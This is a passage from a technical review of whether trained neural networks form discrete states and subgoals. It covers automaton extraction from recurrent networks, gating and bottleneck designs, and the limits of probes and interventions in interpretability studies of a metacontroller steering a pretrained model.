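Tiňo and colleagues studied networks that did learn from examples. They grouped hidden states that gave the same outputs for a set of test strings, rather than dividing the space into cells. This grouping is close to the definition that Kolen had accused others of ignoring. For a three-state machine, a network with two recurrent units divided its space into three connected regions. In their successful networks, whenever a symbol should leave the machine's state unchanged, repeating that symbol drew the network towards a fixed point. When repeating a symbol should move the machine through a cycle of five states, the network settled into a repeating orbit of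 five points.

They also found a trained network that behaved much like the point on the circle. The task has four states, A to D. The symbol b moves the machine to the next state until it reaches D, and the symbol a leaves the state unchanged. The training strings contained at most five a's in a row. A network with two recurrent units learned them all, but it had stable points only for A and D. In states B and C, it started close to the border between the two basins, where its activity changes slowly. It could therefore give the right answers for a while, including for eight a's after a single b, before it drifted from B towards D and from C towards A. An analyst who used only short strings could extract the correct four-state machine from this network, even though it had only two stable points. A network with three recurrent units formed all four.

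### Making the grid finer

One can test the objection about the choice of cells by extracting automata from the same network with a coarse grid and a finer one, as Blair and Pollack (1995) did in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*. If the network is a finite automaton, the largest extracted machine should stop growing once the grid is fine enough; otherwise it should keep growing. Blair and Pollack cite a proof by Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, that the grid method of Giles and colleagues finds the right automaton if the network implements one robustly and the grid is fine enough.

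Blair and Pollack trained networks with two hidden units on seven small sets of strings, the Tomita languages, which researchers often use as a benchmark. The table gives the number of states in the largest automaton they extracted:

| Tomita language | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | Smallest automaton known to fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
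| 4, when first learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, when first learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 did not become finite automata after 10,000 rounds of training, so a small automaton extracted from one of them would have come from the observer. The network for language 4 did become a finite automaton, between rounds 371 and 372. The largest extracted machine shrank from 2,564 states to 4, although the connection strengths moved a distance of only 0.004. The grid was the same in both rounds, so the change must have come from the network.

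The hidden states of the network for language 5 look like scattered points with no obvious clusters, but the network passed the test, with seven states on the finer grid. A network can therefore be a finite automaton without visible clusters. Clusters also do not show that a network is the automaton the task requires, because an untrained network can have them.

Some networks that fail the test have learned to count. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe networks trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Each a moves the activity closer to one fixed point, and each b moves it further from another at a matching rate. For example, if each a halves a distance and each b doubles it, the distance returns to its starting value after equal numbers of a's and b's. Several networks trained on up to 11 a's also handled 12 and 13, and one reached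 18, so they had not simply stored a separate state for each number they had seen.

Such a counter has no fixed number of states, but it relies on precision. After ten halvings, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.001, and noise of that size destroys the count. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, prove that even arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata. Their result doesn't justify the small automata that an observer might extract, because matching a noisy counter may require a separate state for every number the counter can still distinguish.

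### Letting the network set the number of states

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) do not choose the number of cells in advance. They start with a tree that has a separate state for each prefix of the test strings, and label each state with the network's output. They then merge two states if their labels match and the corresponding hidden states point in almost the same direction. Finally, they reduce the result to the smallest equivalent automaton.

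They trained each network on 100,000 strings of a Tomita language. They then ran the method on five different samples of test strings, and it recovered the correct automaton every time for languages 1 to 6 and three times out of five for language 7. They compared it with a method adapted from *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). That method sorts the hidden states into a fixed number of clusters, in this case 20. It did equally well on the first six languages but only slightly better than chance on the seventh.

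The observer still has to decide how similar two hidden states must be to count as the same state. With a very loose threshold, the method merged too many states and produced an automaton for language 2 that accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold produced many redundant states, but the final step reduced them to the correct two, so a threshold that is too strict does much less harm than one that is too loose.

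The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Merrill and Tsilivis, who applied the same threshold to networks at different points in training. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states before the final reduction kept falling after the networks reached perfect accuracy, though it occasionally jumped upwards. The observer's choices stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the fall. The fall is consistent with the merging of hidden states that van Rossem and Saxe later analysed mathematically.

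These results also suggest that the sceptical view is most likely to be right when the training data fit many different languages. Blair and Pollack used small training sets of this kind, and they suggest that more comprehensive training might have led to finite automata. Merrill and Tsilivis used far more data, but their networks were also larger and they did not repeat the test with two grids.

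### Telling real states from imposed ones

Four tests follow from this dispute. None is sufficient alone, because each has cases in which it misleads.

One test is to disturb the hidden state and continue with the same input. If the network has a real state there, the disturbed activity should return to it. The point on the circle fails, because a push of 0.01 leaves it 0.01 ahead permanently. The untrained unit h(next) = ¼h + ¾x passes, but only because each step shrinks every difference in h to a quarter of its size, including any that marked which state it was in. So a researcher also has to check that the difference between two supposed states lasts while the differences within each state shrink.

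*Accuracy on much longer inputs* is another test, but the inputs have to be of the right kind. The network of Tiňo and colleagues that lacked stable points for B and C gave correct answers for up to eight a's after one b and up to ten a's after two. A longer run after the first or second b occurs in only about one in 400 random strings with equal numbers of a's and b's. A test on random strings, even very long ones, could therefore easily miss the fault, whereas a single b followed by a hundred a's would reveal it.

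The researcher can also *make the partition finer* and see whether the number of states stops changing. The point on the circle appears to have eight states with eight cells and 1,000 states with 1,000 cells. A grid is practical only for very small networks, though. The robot's base model has a residual stream of 256 numbers, and dividing each number's range in two would give about 10⁷⁷ cells. For larger networks, a researcher could instead vary a similarity threshold, as Merrill and Tsilivis did.

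The last test is to compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same design, using the same inputs and analysis. This is particularly important for the robot, because its inputs include its position on the floor. Even with random connection strengths, the network's hidden states would probably cluster by location, and a robot walking to the blue square usually spends its last steps near that square. Some clusters would then appear to stand for "reach blue" in a network that had never learned to predict an action. A fairer comparison would use moments when robots with different targets pass through the same cell in the same direction, since an untrained network would have much less information to separate them.

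## The view that discreteness comes from the design

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show what training added, but not what the designers added, because both networks have the same design. Designers who expect a task to have parts often build in something that makes the parts easier to find, such as units that change slowly, a list of possible states or a penalty on switching. According to the view that discreteness comes from the design, gradient descent finds discrete parts only when the designer supplies this kind of help.

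Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, describe a general reason to expect this, the "identification problem". A network with several modules can often divide its work among them in many ways that fit the data equally well. Suppose a network has two modules with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and its output is (c₁W₁ + c₂W₂)x, where the gates c₁ and c₂ set how much each module contributes. It has to compute Ax in one task and Bx in another. At least two solutions have zero error:

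| Solution | W₁ | W₂ | Gates in task A | Gates in task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A | B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Mixed | A + B | A − B | ½ and ½ | ½ and −½ |

Only the first has a module for each task, but the error gives gradient descent no reason to prefer it.

### Constraints on the gates

Sandbrink and colleagues tested which conditions lead a network to the separate solution. Their network learned two tasks that alternated in blocks, without labels or any signal that a block had ended. Gradient descent adjusted both the weights and the gates. They made the gates learn faster than the weights, and penalised both negative gates and gates whose overall size differed from 1. The mixed solution in the table has negative gates, so it would be penalised.

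In early blocks, this network relearned the current task by changing both modules. Later, each module specialised in one task, and the network switched between tasks by changing only the gates, which took less and less time. The same network without the constraints also reached a low error in the early blocks, but it kept overwriting its weights and never became faster at switching.

The constraints don't force the modules to specialise. Matrices of 1.5A − 0.5B and 1.5B − 0.5A, with gates of 0.75 and 0.25, satisfy all of them, yet each module still mixes the tasks. Specialisation comes from a feedback loop during learning. The update to a module's weights is proportional to its gate, so a module with a nearly closed gate keeps what it has learned. The update to a gate depends on how well its module's weights match the current error, so the gates move faster when the modules are specialised.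 Each effect strengthens the other if the blocks are long enough for the gates to settle.

This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the two networks differ only in their constraints. However, the comparison removes all the constraints at once, and the researchers found that the faster gates become unnecessary if the tasks have enough dimensions. Gradient descent also continues to adjust these gates while the network is in use, whereas the robot's metacontroller has fixed connection strengths by then and has to compute its gate from its current activity.

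### Slow units

Designers can also favour a hierarchy by making some units slower than others. Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, trained a recurrent network to control a small humanoid robot. The robot learned five behaviours, such as moving a block up and down three times or clapping its hands. Each unit in the network has a potential u that follows

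τ du/dt = −u + input,

where a larger time constant τ makes the unit slower. The network has 60 fast units with τ = 5 and 20 slow units with τ = 70. Without input, a slow unit keeps about 56 per cent of its potential after 40 steps, and a fast unit keeps less than 0.1 per cent.

After training, the fast units repeated the same pattern each time the robot repeated a movement. The slow units changed gradually over the whole behaviour, and their activity hardly depended on where the block was. The researchers then retrained only the slow units' connections, and the robot learned new combinations, such as moving the block up and down and then left and right. When both groups of units had the same time constant, the network learned these combinations significantly worse.

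The difference in speed therefore helped the network to separate movements from their order, but the slow units drifted rather than switched, so it did not produce discrete states. Yamashita and Tani had chosen not to use separate modules with a gate to select between them. A robot that reaches for a block in five places should use one module for all five movements. But a sharp division requires different movements to have different modules, and similar movements then compete for the same one. This is similar to Botvinick and Plaut's objection to fixed schemas.

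*Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Doya and Tani, 2019) uses a similar design for a simulated wheeled robot that has to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order. The network's upper level has a time constant of 8, compared with 2 for the lower level, and learns to predict rewards over a longer period, roughly 50 steps compared with 12. After training, the robot succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts. Activity in the upper level followed a similar course in every attempt, although the target positions and wheel movements differed.

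However, the robot received a reward on reaching each correct target, and its sensors included the current reward. It therefore got a signal at the end of each part, which the four-legged robot never did. When the researchers did not train the upper level to predict rewards, the robot learned more slowly but reached a similar success rate.

### A list of states

A more direct approach is to make the network choose from a list. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, assume that the task needs a finite set of states and that the network's actual hidden state is one of them plus some noise. Their network, DOLCE, keeps a list of points called centres. At each step it replaces the hidden state h with an average of the centres, each weighted by the probability that h is a noisy version of it. If all centres are equally common and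 equally noisy, the weight of centre c is proportional to

exp(−|h − c|² / 2σ²),

where σ is the assumed size of the noise. Suppose there are two centres, at 0 and 1, and the hidden state is 0.3. With σ = 1, the network replaces it with 0.45, and with σ = 0.2 it replaces it with 0.007. The first replacement blends the two centres and the second is almost the same as rounding to the nearest one. Both are smooth functions of h, so gradient descent can still train the network.

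Das and Mozer tie the noise level σ to the training error, so the noise shrinks as the network improves. Once the error is close to zero, the network by design rounds each hidden state to one of a set of centres, so the sharpness of the states is evidence only that training succeeded. The network still learns where the centres lie and how the input moves it between them. It also learns how many centres it needs, because an extra loss term removes unneeded ones.

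The researchers trained networks on the Tomita languages, with only 50 to 150 strings for each, and tested them on 3,000 new strings. DOLCE made fewer errors than a network without clustering, a network that rounded rigidly throughout training, and a network whose states were clustered only after training. The small training sets may partly explain why the network without clustering did worse. In van Rossem and Saxe's experiments, plain networks also failed to form a finite machine with too little data, but succeeded with more.

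Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) found in *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* that the internal states of ordinary networks trained on such tasks tend to form discrete clusters without any help. On long strings, though, the states gradually drifted away from the clusters, so the researchers added rounding to the feedback connections. If this is typical, the design does more to stabilize the discrete states than to create them.

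A list can also contain the parts of a task rather than hidden states. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) combines two systems for laboratory tasks such as remembering a direction and then responding towards it. The "what" system is a probabilistic model that divides each trial into epochs, such as a stimulus, a delay and a response. The "how" system is a recurrent network with a set of connection strengths for each epoch. At any moment it uses the average of these sets, weighted by the probability of each epoch. The "what" system receives the name of the task but not the epochs, and it adds a new epoch to its list when no existing one fits.

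After training on three tasks, the combined system reached about 83 per cent accuracy on a fourth in 40 trials, even though the recurrent network's connections no longer changed. Three networks without a list of epochs reached between 53 and 64 per cent after 512 trials of full training. Shan and colleagues also trained a design in which one network adjusts another's connections and both learn together, but it quickly forgot earlier tasks when it learned new ones.

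The list clearly helps with reuse, much as Cooper and Shallice argued that explicit goals would, but its parts may differ from those that training would produce. For example, Shan and colleagues use separate epochs for responding towards a remembered direction and away from it, because the two responses relate differently to the stimulus. They point out that recurrent networks trained on many tasks at once seem to use the same state for both responses.

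Some designers supply the subgoals themselves. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) raises the objection that this assumes what the agent should discover, and that the resulting method is only as general as its subgoals. It proposes deriving options from the agent's observations alone.

### Rules for when to change

Other designs don't specify the states in advance, but they do specify when the network should switch between them. In *Thalamus* (2022), a recurrent network receives a task embedding, a list of numbers that changes how strongly its units respond. The tasks arrive in sequence without labels. If accuracy falls more than 0.1 below its running average, the algorithm stops changing the connections and uses gradient descent to look for a better embedding. If that fails, it goes back to changing the connections, which amounts to learning a new task.

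On a stream of five tasks, this method needed about 15 per cent as many changes to the connections as an ordinary network, and its average accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary network. It needed about eleven times as many updates in total, because it adjusted the embedding so often. The threshold makes transitions between tasks abrupt, but the embedding can take any value, and the embeddings for a task drifted over time, so the network had no fixed state for each task.

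Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues penalise change directly in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (2024). Their system, THICK, predicts what an agent will see next and keeps a short vector called the context, which changes only when a gate opens. An L0 penalty counts the openings, so the penalty is the same for a slight opening as for a full one. In one game, the context changed when the agent found a key, picked it up, opened a door or left the room. In a simulation of a robot arm, it changed when the arm grasped a door handle. A higher level of the system then learned to predict the situation just before the next change.

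The researchers didn't specify that keys and handles matter, so these changes reflect something THICK learned about the environment. But they adjusted the penalty's weight for each kind of environment, which gave them some influence over how finely the system divided events.

The designs differ mainly in how much they leave to training:

| Design | Discrete by construction | Learned |
|---|---|---|
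| Yamashita and Tani | No internal variable, but a separate starting state for each behaviour | The movements and the transitions between them |
| Han and colleagues | No internal variable, but a reward at each target | The movements and the record of progress |
| Das and Mozer | The hidden states at the end of successful training | The number of states, their positions and the transitions |
| Shan and colleagues | The epochs, each with its own connections | Which epochs exist and what the network does in each |
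| *Thalamus* | The rule for starting to look for a new embedding | The embeddings |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | The count of gate openings and the categories of high-level action | When the context changes and what it represents |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | No internal variable, but a gate that can hold a code | When the gate opens and what the codes do |

### Why a closed gate is cheap

The metacontroller has less discrete structure built in than most of these designs, but its bottleneck penalises information, which indirectly favours rare switching.

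With four equally likely subgoals, a code that identifies one of them without error has to carry ln 4, or about 1.39 *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The average penalty for such a code can't be lower than this. Kobayashi and colleagues apply the penalty at every step, but while the gate is shut, the encoder can output pure noise, which incurs no penalty and which the metacontroller ignores.

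For a recording of 60 steps with three subgoals, the encoder uses 3 × 1.39, or about 4.2 nats, if it specifies each subgoal once and the gate stays shut in between. If the gate is always open, the encoder has to specify the current subgoal at each of the 60 steps, which takes about 83 nats. Both versions give the base model the same information about the subgoal, so the training objective favours the first even though it contains no explicit penalty on switching.

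The same penalty discourages half-open gates. Suppose the metacontroller has to move one number in its code from 0 to 2 in a single step, with a final standard deviation of 0.25. If the gate opens fully, the candidate needs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the penalty is 2.9 nats. If the gate opens only to 0.5, the candidate needs a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the penalty rises to 8.3 nats. Moving the code over several steps instead would incur the penalty for several informative candidates.

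We would therefore expect this design to produce a nearly binary gate if training works well. The calculation doesn't explain why the gate opens at changes of subgoal. Three openings at arbitrary moments could incur just as small a penalty, so the timing must depend on how much each opening improves the predictions.

### The gap in the rate-distortion plot

A *rate-distortion plot* shows this trade-off between information and accuracy. In the version Kobayashi and colleagues use, the vertical axis is the rate, which is the bottleneck's penalty before multiplication by α, and the horizontal axis is the distortion, which is the error in predicting actions. Each point is one trained metacontroller. A small α penalizes information only lightly, so the rate is high and the error is low. Increasing α lowers the rate and raises the error, so training at many values of α traces out a curve.

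With a frozen base model, the curve has a horizontal gap. The metacontrollers on one side have gates that open when the subgoal changes, while those on the other side use slightly less information but predict much worse.

Some made-up numbers show why this matters for training, which minimises the error plus α times the rate:

| What the code carries | Rate | Error | Total for α = 0.05 | Total for α = 0.3 | Total for α = 1 |
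|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the subgoals | 10 | 39 | 39.5 | 42 | **49** |
| The subgoals | 20 | 30 | 31 | **36** | 50 |
| The subgoals and details of the movement | 60 | 26 | **29** | 44 | 86 |

The middle solution has the lowest total for every α between 0.1 and 0.9. The first 10 units of extra rate reduce the error by 9, and the next 40 reduce it by only 4. Because of this sharp bend in the curve, the designer doesn't have to choose α precisely to get a code for subgoals. On a smooth curve without a gap or a sharp bend, a small change in α would usually give a slightly different compromise.

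The plot is therefore evidence against the idea that the bottleneck simply fixes the number of switches. The bottleneck penalizes information, and the gap shows that information about subgoals helps this base model unusually much per bit.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers drew the curves for one randomly chosen base model per environment, with ten training runs at each value of α, because the curves of different base models would have blurred together. They also judged by hand which runs had switching that matched the subgoals. In the grid world, they replaced the usual gate with a Gumbel-Sigmoid gate, which approximates a random yes-or-no choice with a smooth function, because it gave a cleaner curve. With some settings, such a gate favours values near 0 and 1 by construction. The robot's curve is more informative on this point because it came from a model with the ordinary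 gate.

### What happens when both networks train together

Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis without freezing the base model, so gradient descent adjusted it together with the metacontroller. The objective, gate and bottleneck were the same, but the gap at the subgoals disappeared. For most values of α, the gate opened once at the beginning of the recording and then stayed shut.

This collapse may happen because identifying a whole task with one code takes less information than identifying its three subgoals separately. Each environment has only sixteen recorded tasks, so if they are equally common, a single code needs ln 16, or 2.8 nats. Separate codes for the three subgoals need 4.2 nats in total, because the reference distribution is the same at every step and doesn't reflect that only two subgoals can follow the previous one. A base model whose weights can change can learn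 to carry out a whole task from one early code, so the metacontroller doesn't need to switch again. A frozen base model can't adapt in this way, and one fixed steering matrix can probably take it to one subgoal but not through three different ones in the right order.

On this explanation, the joint version found a solution with a lower objective than the one the researchers wanted. The gate and the bottleneck still favoured rare switching, but the objective was lowest when a single code stood for the whole task. A design that favours rare switching can thus produce three parts or one, depending on what the base model can do with each code.

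In the grid world, the jointly trained base model started from random connection strengths, so it lacked both pretraining and freezing. The robot's base model started from its pretrained state, but its activations still stopped matching the subgoals. The robot experiment is the better comparison because it shows that organising the activations through pretraining isn't enough if later training can reorganise them.

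The result gives the design view some support, because the designers chose to freeze the network. But the network had already learned to predict actions without a switching gate, a bottleneck or a list of subgoals. Freezing preserves what it learned, and does not specify for the metacontroller how many subgoals there are or when they change.

### The effects of pretraining

If the useful structure comes from the frozen model, how that model was trained should matter. In the grid world, the researchers trained base models with four, six and eight layers and varied several settings. They then trained one steering matrix for each true subgoal and measured how often the steered model completed a longer task with its subgoals in a new order.

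Longer pretraining generally helped at all three depths. So did *weight decay*, which shrinks the connection strengths slightly at every training step, although too much made the results worse. Weight decay isn't specific to subgoals. It may reduce how much the base model memorises details, in the same way that small initial weights led van Rossem and Saxe's networks to merge their states, but the experiment doesn't establish this mechanism.

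Some training on predicting the next observation also helped. When this part of the loss had very little weight, some base models formed no usable representation of the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is peculiar to their grid world. Still, the designers choose what the network predicts, and two plausible choices can lead to different internal structure.

These experiments show that pretraining makes a base model easier to steer, but not that it makes the metacontroller's switching sharper. The researchers supplied the true subgoal at every step and kept the gate fully open, so the metacontroller had no boundaries to find. A base model could be easy to steer towards blue and red while representing the change between them gradually.

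### How much the design explains

The gate and the bottleneck together are enough to explain why the switches are few and nearly complete, so the nearly binary gate is not evidence that the base model has discrete states.

The locations of the switches come instead from the recordings and the pretrained model. The next target in the recordings is unpredictable, so it is useful to have a code for each subgoal. The pretrained model can turn one constant code into a long movement, so one code is enough for each subgoal. Joint training, in which the base model could change, used the same recordings, gate and bottleneck but collapsed to a single switch, which suggests that both the unpredictable targets and the pretrained model are necessary.

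The strict form of the design view is wrong, because Van Rossem and Saxe's odd-even network became a finite machine without a gate, bottleneck or list of states. Counting its small initial weights as a favourable design would make the view almost impossible to refute, since every network has initial weights of some size. A weaker and more convincing version is that modest features of the design can decide whether a network finds a discrete solution when the data allow several. The experiments by Sandbrink and colleagues directly support this version.

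The robot experiment lacks several controls that would help show more exactly how much each factor contributed to the result. The most direct would change the reference distribution so that repeating the previous code carries no penalty. An open gate would then be penalized no more than a closed one as long as the subgoal stayed the same. If the gate still opened only when the subgoal changed, the information penalty could not be the main reason.

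Another control would be to use the same metacontroller on recordings without subgoals, such as those of a robot following a target that moves smoothly and unpredictably. Any abrupt switches there would have to come from the design. A third control would be to keep the gate fully open and check whether the codes still jump when the subgoal changes. Kobayashi and colleagues trained such metacontrollers for their reinforcement-learning experiments, so this control would need only a new measurement.

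Finally, researchers could freeze base models at different points in pretraining and measure how well the gate's openings match the subgoals with each model. If the match appeared only once the base model could be steered to single subgoals, that would suggest the boundaries depend on what the base model had learned. The joint-training comparison would also be clearer if the grid-world model started from its pretrained state, as the robot's did, and if researchers tested many base models in each environment instead of one.

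## Whether the network uses the structure

A network can carry information that its behaviour doesn't depend on. For example, a network that steers a robot might have two hidden numbers. The first is 1 when the robot should head for blue and −1 when it should head for red. The second is a copy, scaled down to 0.01 or −0.01. The output depends only on the first. A linear probe can read the subgoal from either number with perfect accuracy, but only flipping the sign of the first changes where the robot goes.

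An intervention can distinguish the two numbers because it changes one part of the activations while keeping the input the same. Kobayashi and colleagues used both methods on their base models. Recent work on other networks shows how each method can mislead.

### Probes that find unused directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer that predicts symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. To predict well, the transformer has to estimate the probability of each state, much as the robot's base model has to estimate the current subgoal. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, but the output hardly changed when they altered the activations along the probe's directions.

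The reason lies in how such a probe sets its weights. Consider directions along which the activations vary independently of each other. The probe's weight for one of them is

w = c / (v + r),

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, v is the variance of the activations along it, and r is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose the network uses a direction with c = 1 and v = 4, and ignores another with c = v = 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the probe points mainly along the ignored direction. With r = 0.1, they are 0.24 and 0.001.

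Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by testing which probe steered the transformer best. The chosen probe had about 40 times the reading error of the ordinary probe, but less than a hundredth of its steering error. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their probes without a penalty on large weights, so they could have had the same problem. Their probes choose between categories, though, and the analysis covers only probes that predict continuous quantities.

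Another approach is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the behaviour suffers. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises work by Elazar and colleagues, who did this in 2021. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how important the property was to the task. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large enough loss of information can damage a network.

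### Interventions that create their own effects

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, in which a network sorts inputs of four numbers into classes A and B. One hidden unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is 0 for the A inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and −1 and −2 for the B inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit is never active in normal use.

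To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit's result rises to 0.5, and the network answers A. This is the expected answer, but it comes entirely from a unit that the network doesn't normally use to recognise A. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how often such hidden pathways matter in practice.

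Training an intervention also risks selecting a part of the network's state whose effect is larger than that of the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines methods that learn which part of a language model's state to copy from one input to another. In one model, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. The effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so copying the rest of the state must have moved the answer about two-thirds as far in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the intervention to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects.

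Kobayashi and colleagues also trained their steering to maximize the probability of the recorded actions, so a strong effect on the robot is not by itself evidence that the steering reproduces something the base model does on its own.

### What the probes read

The weakest evidence comes from the linear probes that Kobayashi and colleagues trained to identify the current subgoal in the grid world from the residual stream at each depth of the six-layer transformers. Accuracy was about 30 per cent in the early layers and jumped to about 50 per cent roughly halfway up. Each of the four subgoals appears 12 times in the sixteen recorded tasks, so guessing would give about 25 per cent if the tasks are equally common and the subgoals take equally long.

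Perfect accuracy is impossible, because the model reads only the past. But an observer who remembered only the colours visited, and ignored the direction of movement, could still do much better than 50 per cent. On the way to the first colour of a pair, this observer would be right 25 per cent of the time for the first subgoal and 50 per cent for the other two, because only two pairs can follow any given pair. Once the agent has reached colour 0, the subgoal can only be 0-1. If both halves of each subgoal take equally long, the observer is right about 71 per cent of the time.

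The transformer may hold the missing information in a form that a linear probe can't read. A probe with hidden layers can test for this, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. The information may instead be absent from the residual stream at the current position, because a transformer can look up an earlier visit to colour 0 when needed.

The main text reports in general terms that hidden layers carry information about the subgoals. The appendix adds that accuracy falls again near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps. This could mean that the network uses the subgoal to choose a move and then discards it, since the last layer needs only the move. It could also mean that the network never uses the subgoal and replaces it with more relevant information.

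In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. They trained probes on the raw observation as well as on the network's activations, to measure how much a probe could work out without the network's help. In the grid world, the probes below the first layer provide a similar baseline, because the residual stream there contains only the encoded current observation. The rise to 50 per cent therefore suggests that the transformer adds information from the past, but it doesn't show what the transformer does with that information.

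### Controllers trained with labels

A stronger test used the steering matrices that Kobayashi and colleagues had trained with labels, one matrix for each subgoal. The test can show whether a single fixed matrix is enough to make the base model pursue a given subgoal. Because the matrices were trained with labels, it can't show whether a network finds the subgoals unaided.

The researchers then switched the controllers on in the order a new task required. In the grid world, the new task was 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3, which has six subgoals instead of the three in each recording. None of its five transitions between subgoals occurs in the recordings. The robot's new task was to visit colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and its three transitions are also new. The steered models could solve these tasks, and steering worked best about halfway up the layers, close to where the grid-world probes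 improved.

The depth at which a controller works best is evidence of what the later layers do. A controller near the output would have to produce the right action itself, because few layers follow it. If a controller in the middle works better, the later layers are probably turning its signal into a suitable movement.

The success on new orders shows that the base model can carry out a subgoal without the history that usually precedes it. After the pair 0-1, its training makes 4-5 or 6-7 the likely next pair, but the controller for 2-3 can override this. The subgoals are therefore separable, which they would not be if the model had only memorised sequences.

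It is less clear how much the controller itself contributes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm if nothing limits the map between them. In one of their experiments, such maps perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm. Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers are much more limited. Each is linear, and in the grid world it can use at most 16 independent combinations of the 256 numbers in the residual stream.

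However, even a linear controller can add a connection that the base model lacks. A matrix that reads the blue square's position and turns the robot towards it, like the one in the two-number example of steering, would work even if the base model had no representation of "reach blue", as long as the base model could make the robot walk. Longer pretraining generally improved the controllers, so the base model contributes something important, but this could be better movement rather than a clearer subgoal.

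### Codes found without labels

The metacontroller's codes are stronger evidence of discovery, because their training used no labels. Kobayashi and colleagues drew codes at random and used them to steer the robot. If the robot visited only one colour, they kept the code that was active at that moment as a code for that colour. They then inserted these codes in new layouts.

One test inserted a code at time step 30, when the robot might already be walking towards another square. The robot reached the intended colour in 36 per cent of attempts, up from 23 per cent without steering. Another test activated a code for colour 1 just after the robot had reached colour 0, a transition that never occurs in the recordings. The success rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent.

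These gains are modest, since the robot still failed in about two thirds of attempts in the first test and three quarters in the second. Kobayashi and colleagues consider the first gain significant because the codes came from other layouts and from noisy sampling. The robot also had to turn away from one square to go to another, which it rarely does in the recordings.

Noisy sampling could explain much of the failure. Even without steering, the robot reaches the intended square 23 per cent of the time in the first test and 10 per cent in the second, so it may visit blue while a code unrelated to blue is active. The researchers would then wrongly store that code under blue. Suppose each stored code either works every time or has no effect. If 17 per cent of the codes work, overall success in the first test is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.23, or 36 per cent. If 16 per cent work, success in the second is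 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.10, or 24 per cent. The averages would look the same if every code had a weak effect, so success rates for individual codes would be more informative.

The comparison with an unsteered robot also doesn't show whether a code has a specific meaning, because any fixed code might make the robot walk more purposefully and so reach more squares, including the intended one. A better baseline would be a code for a different colour. If a code for red raised visits to red and lowered visits to blue, it would have a specific meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues show three pairs of paths in which the same "go to blue" code redirects the robot to blue from different situations. This supports a specific meaning but doesn't show how common such redirection is.

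### Learning by choosing codes

The largest effect came from reinforcement learning. The agent was trained on the same new sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. Sampling actions from the base model succeeds only about once in a million attempts. The learning method compares each attempt with the average of its batch, so a batch without any success provides no learning signal.

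Kobayashi and colleagues therefore applied reinforcement learning to the controller codes. They replaced the metacontroller's encoder, which needs information from later in the sequence, with a new network that reads the base model's current and past activations and outputs a code. The base model and the rest of the metacontroller stayed fixed. A threshold turned the gate's value into 0 or 1, so the new network chose a code only when the gate opened.

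This makes the robot much more likely to succeed by chance. If every code led reliably to one colour, and the robot never chose the colour it was already on, one in 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 random attempts would complete the four-colour sequence. Real codes are less reliable, but even a success rate of one in 10,000 would be a hundred times higher than the rate from sampling actions.

The full method reached a high success rate in both environments. (For the robot, the researchers divide the success rate by 0.7, the rate achieved by the agent with compass hints.) Four alternatives failed to learn within a million attempts:

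| Alternative | Difference from the full method |
|---|---|
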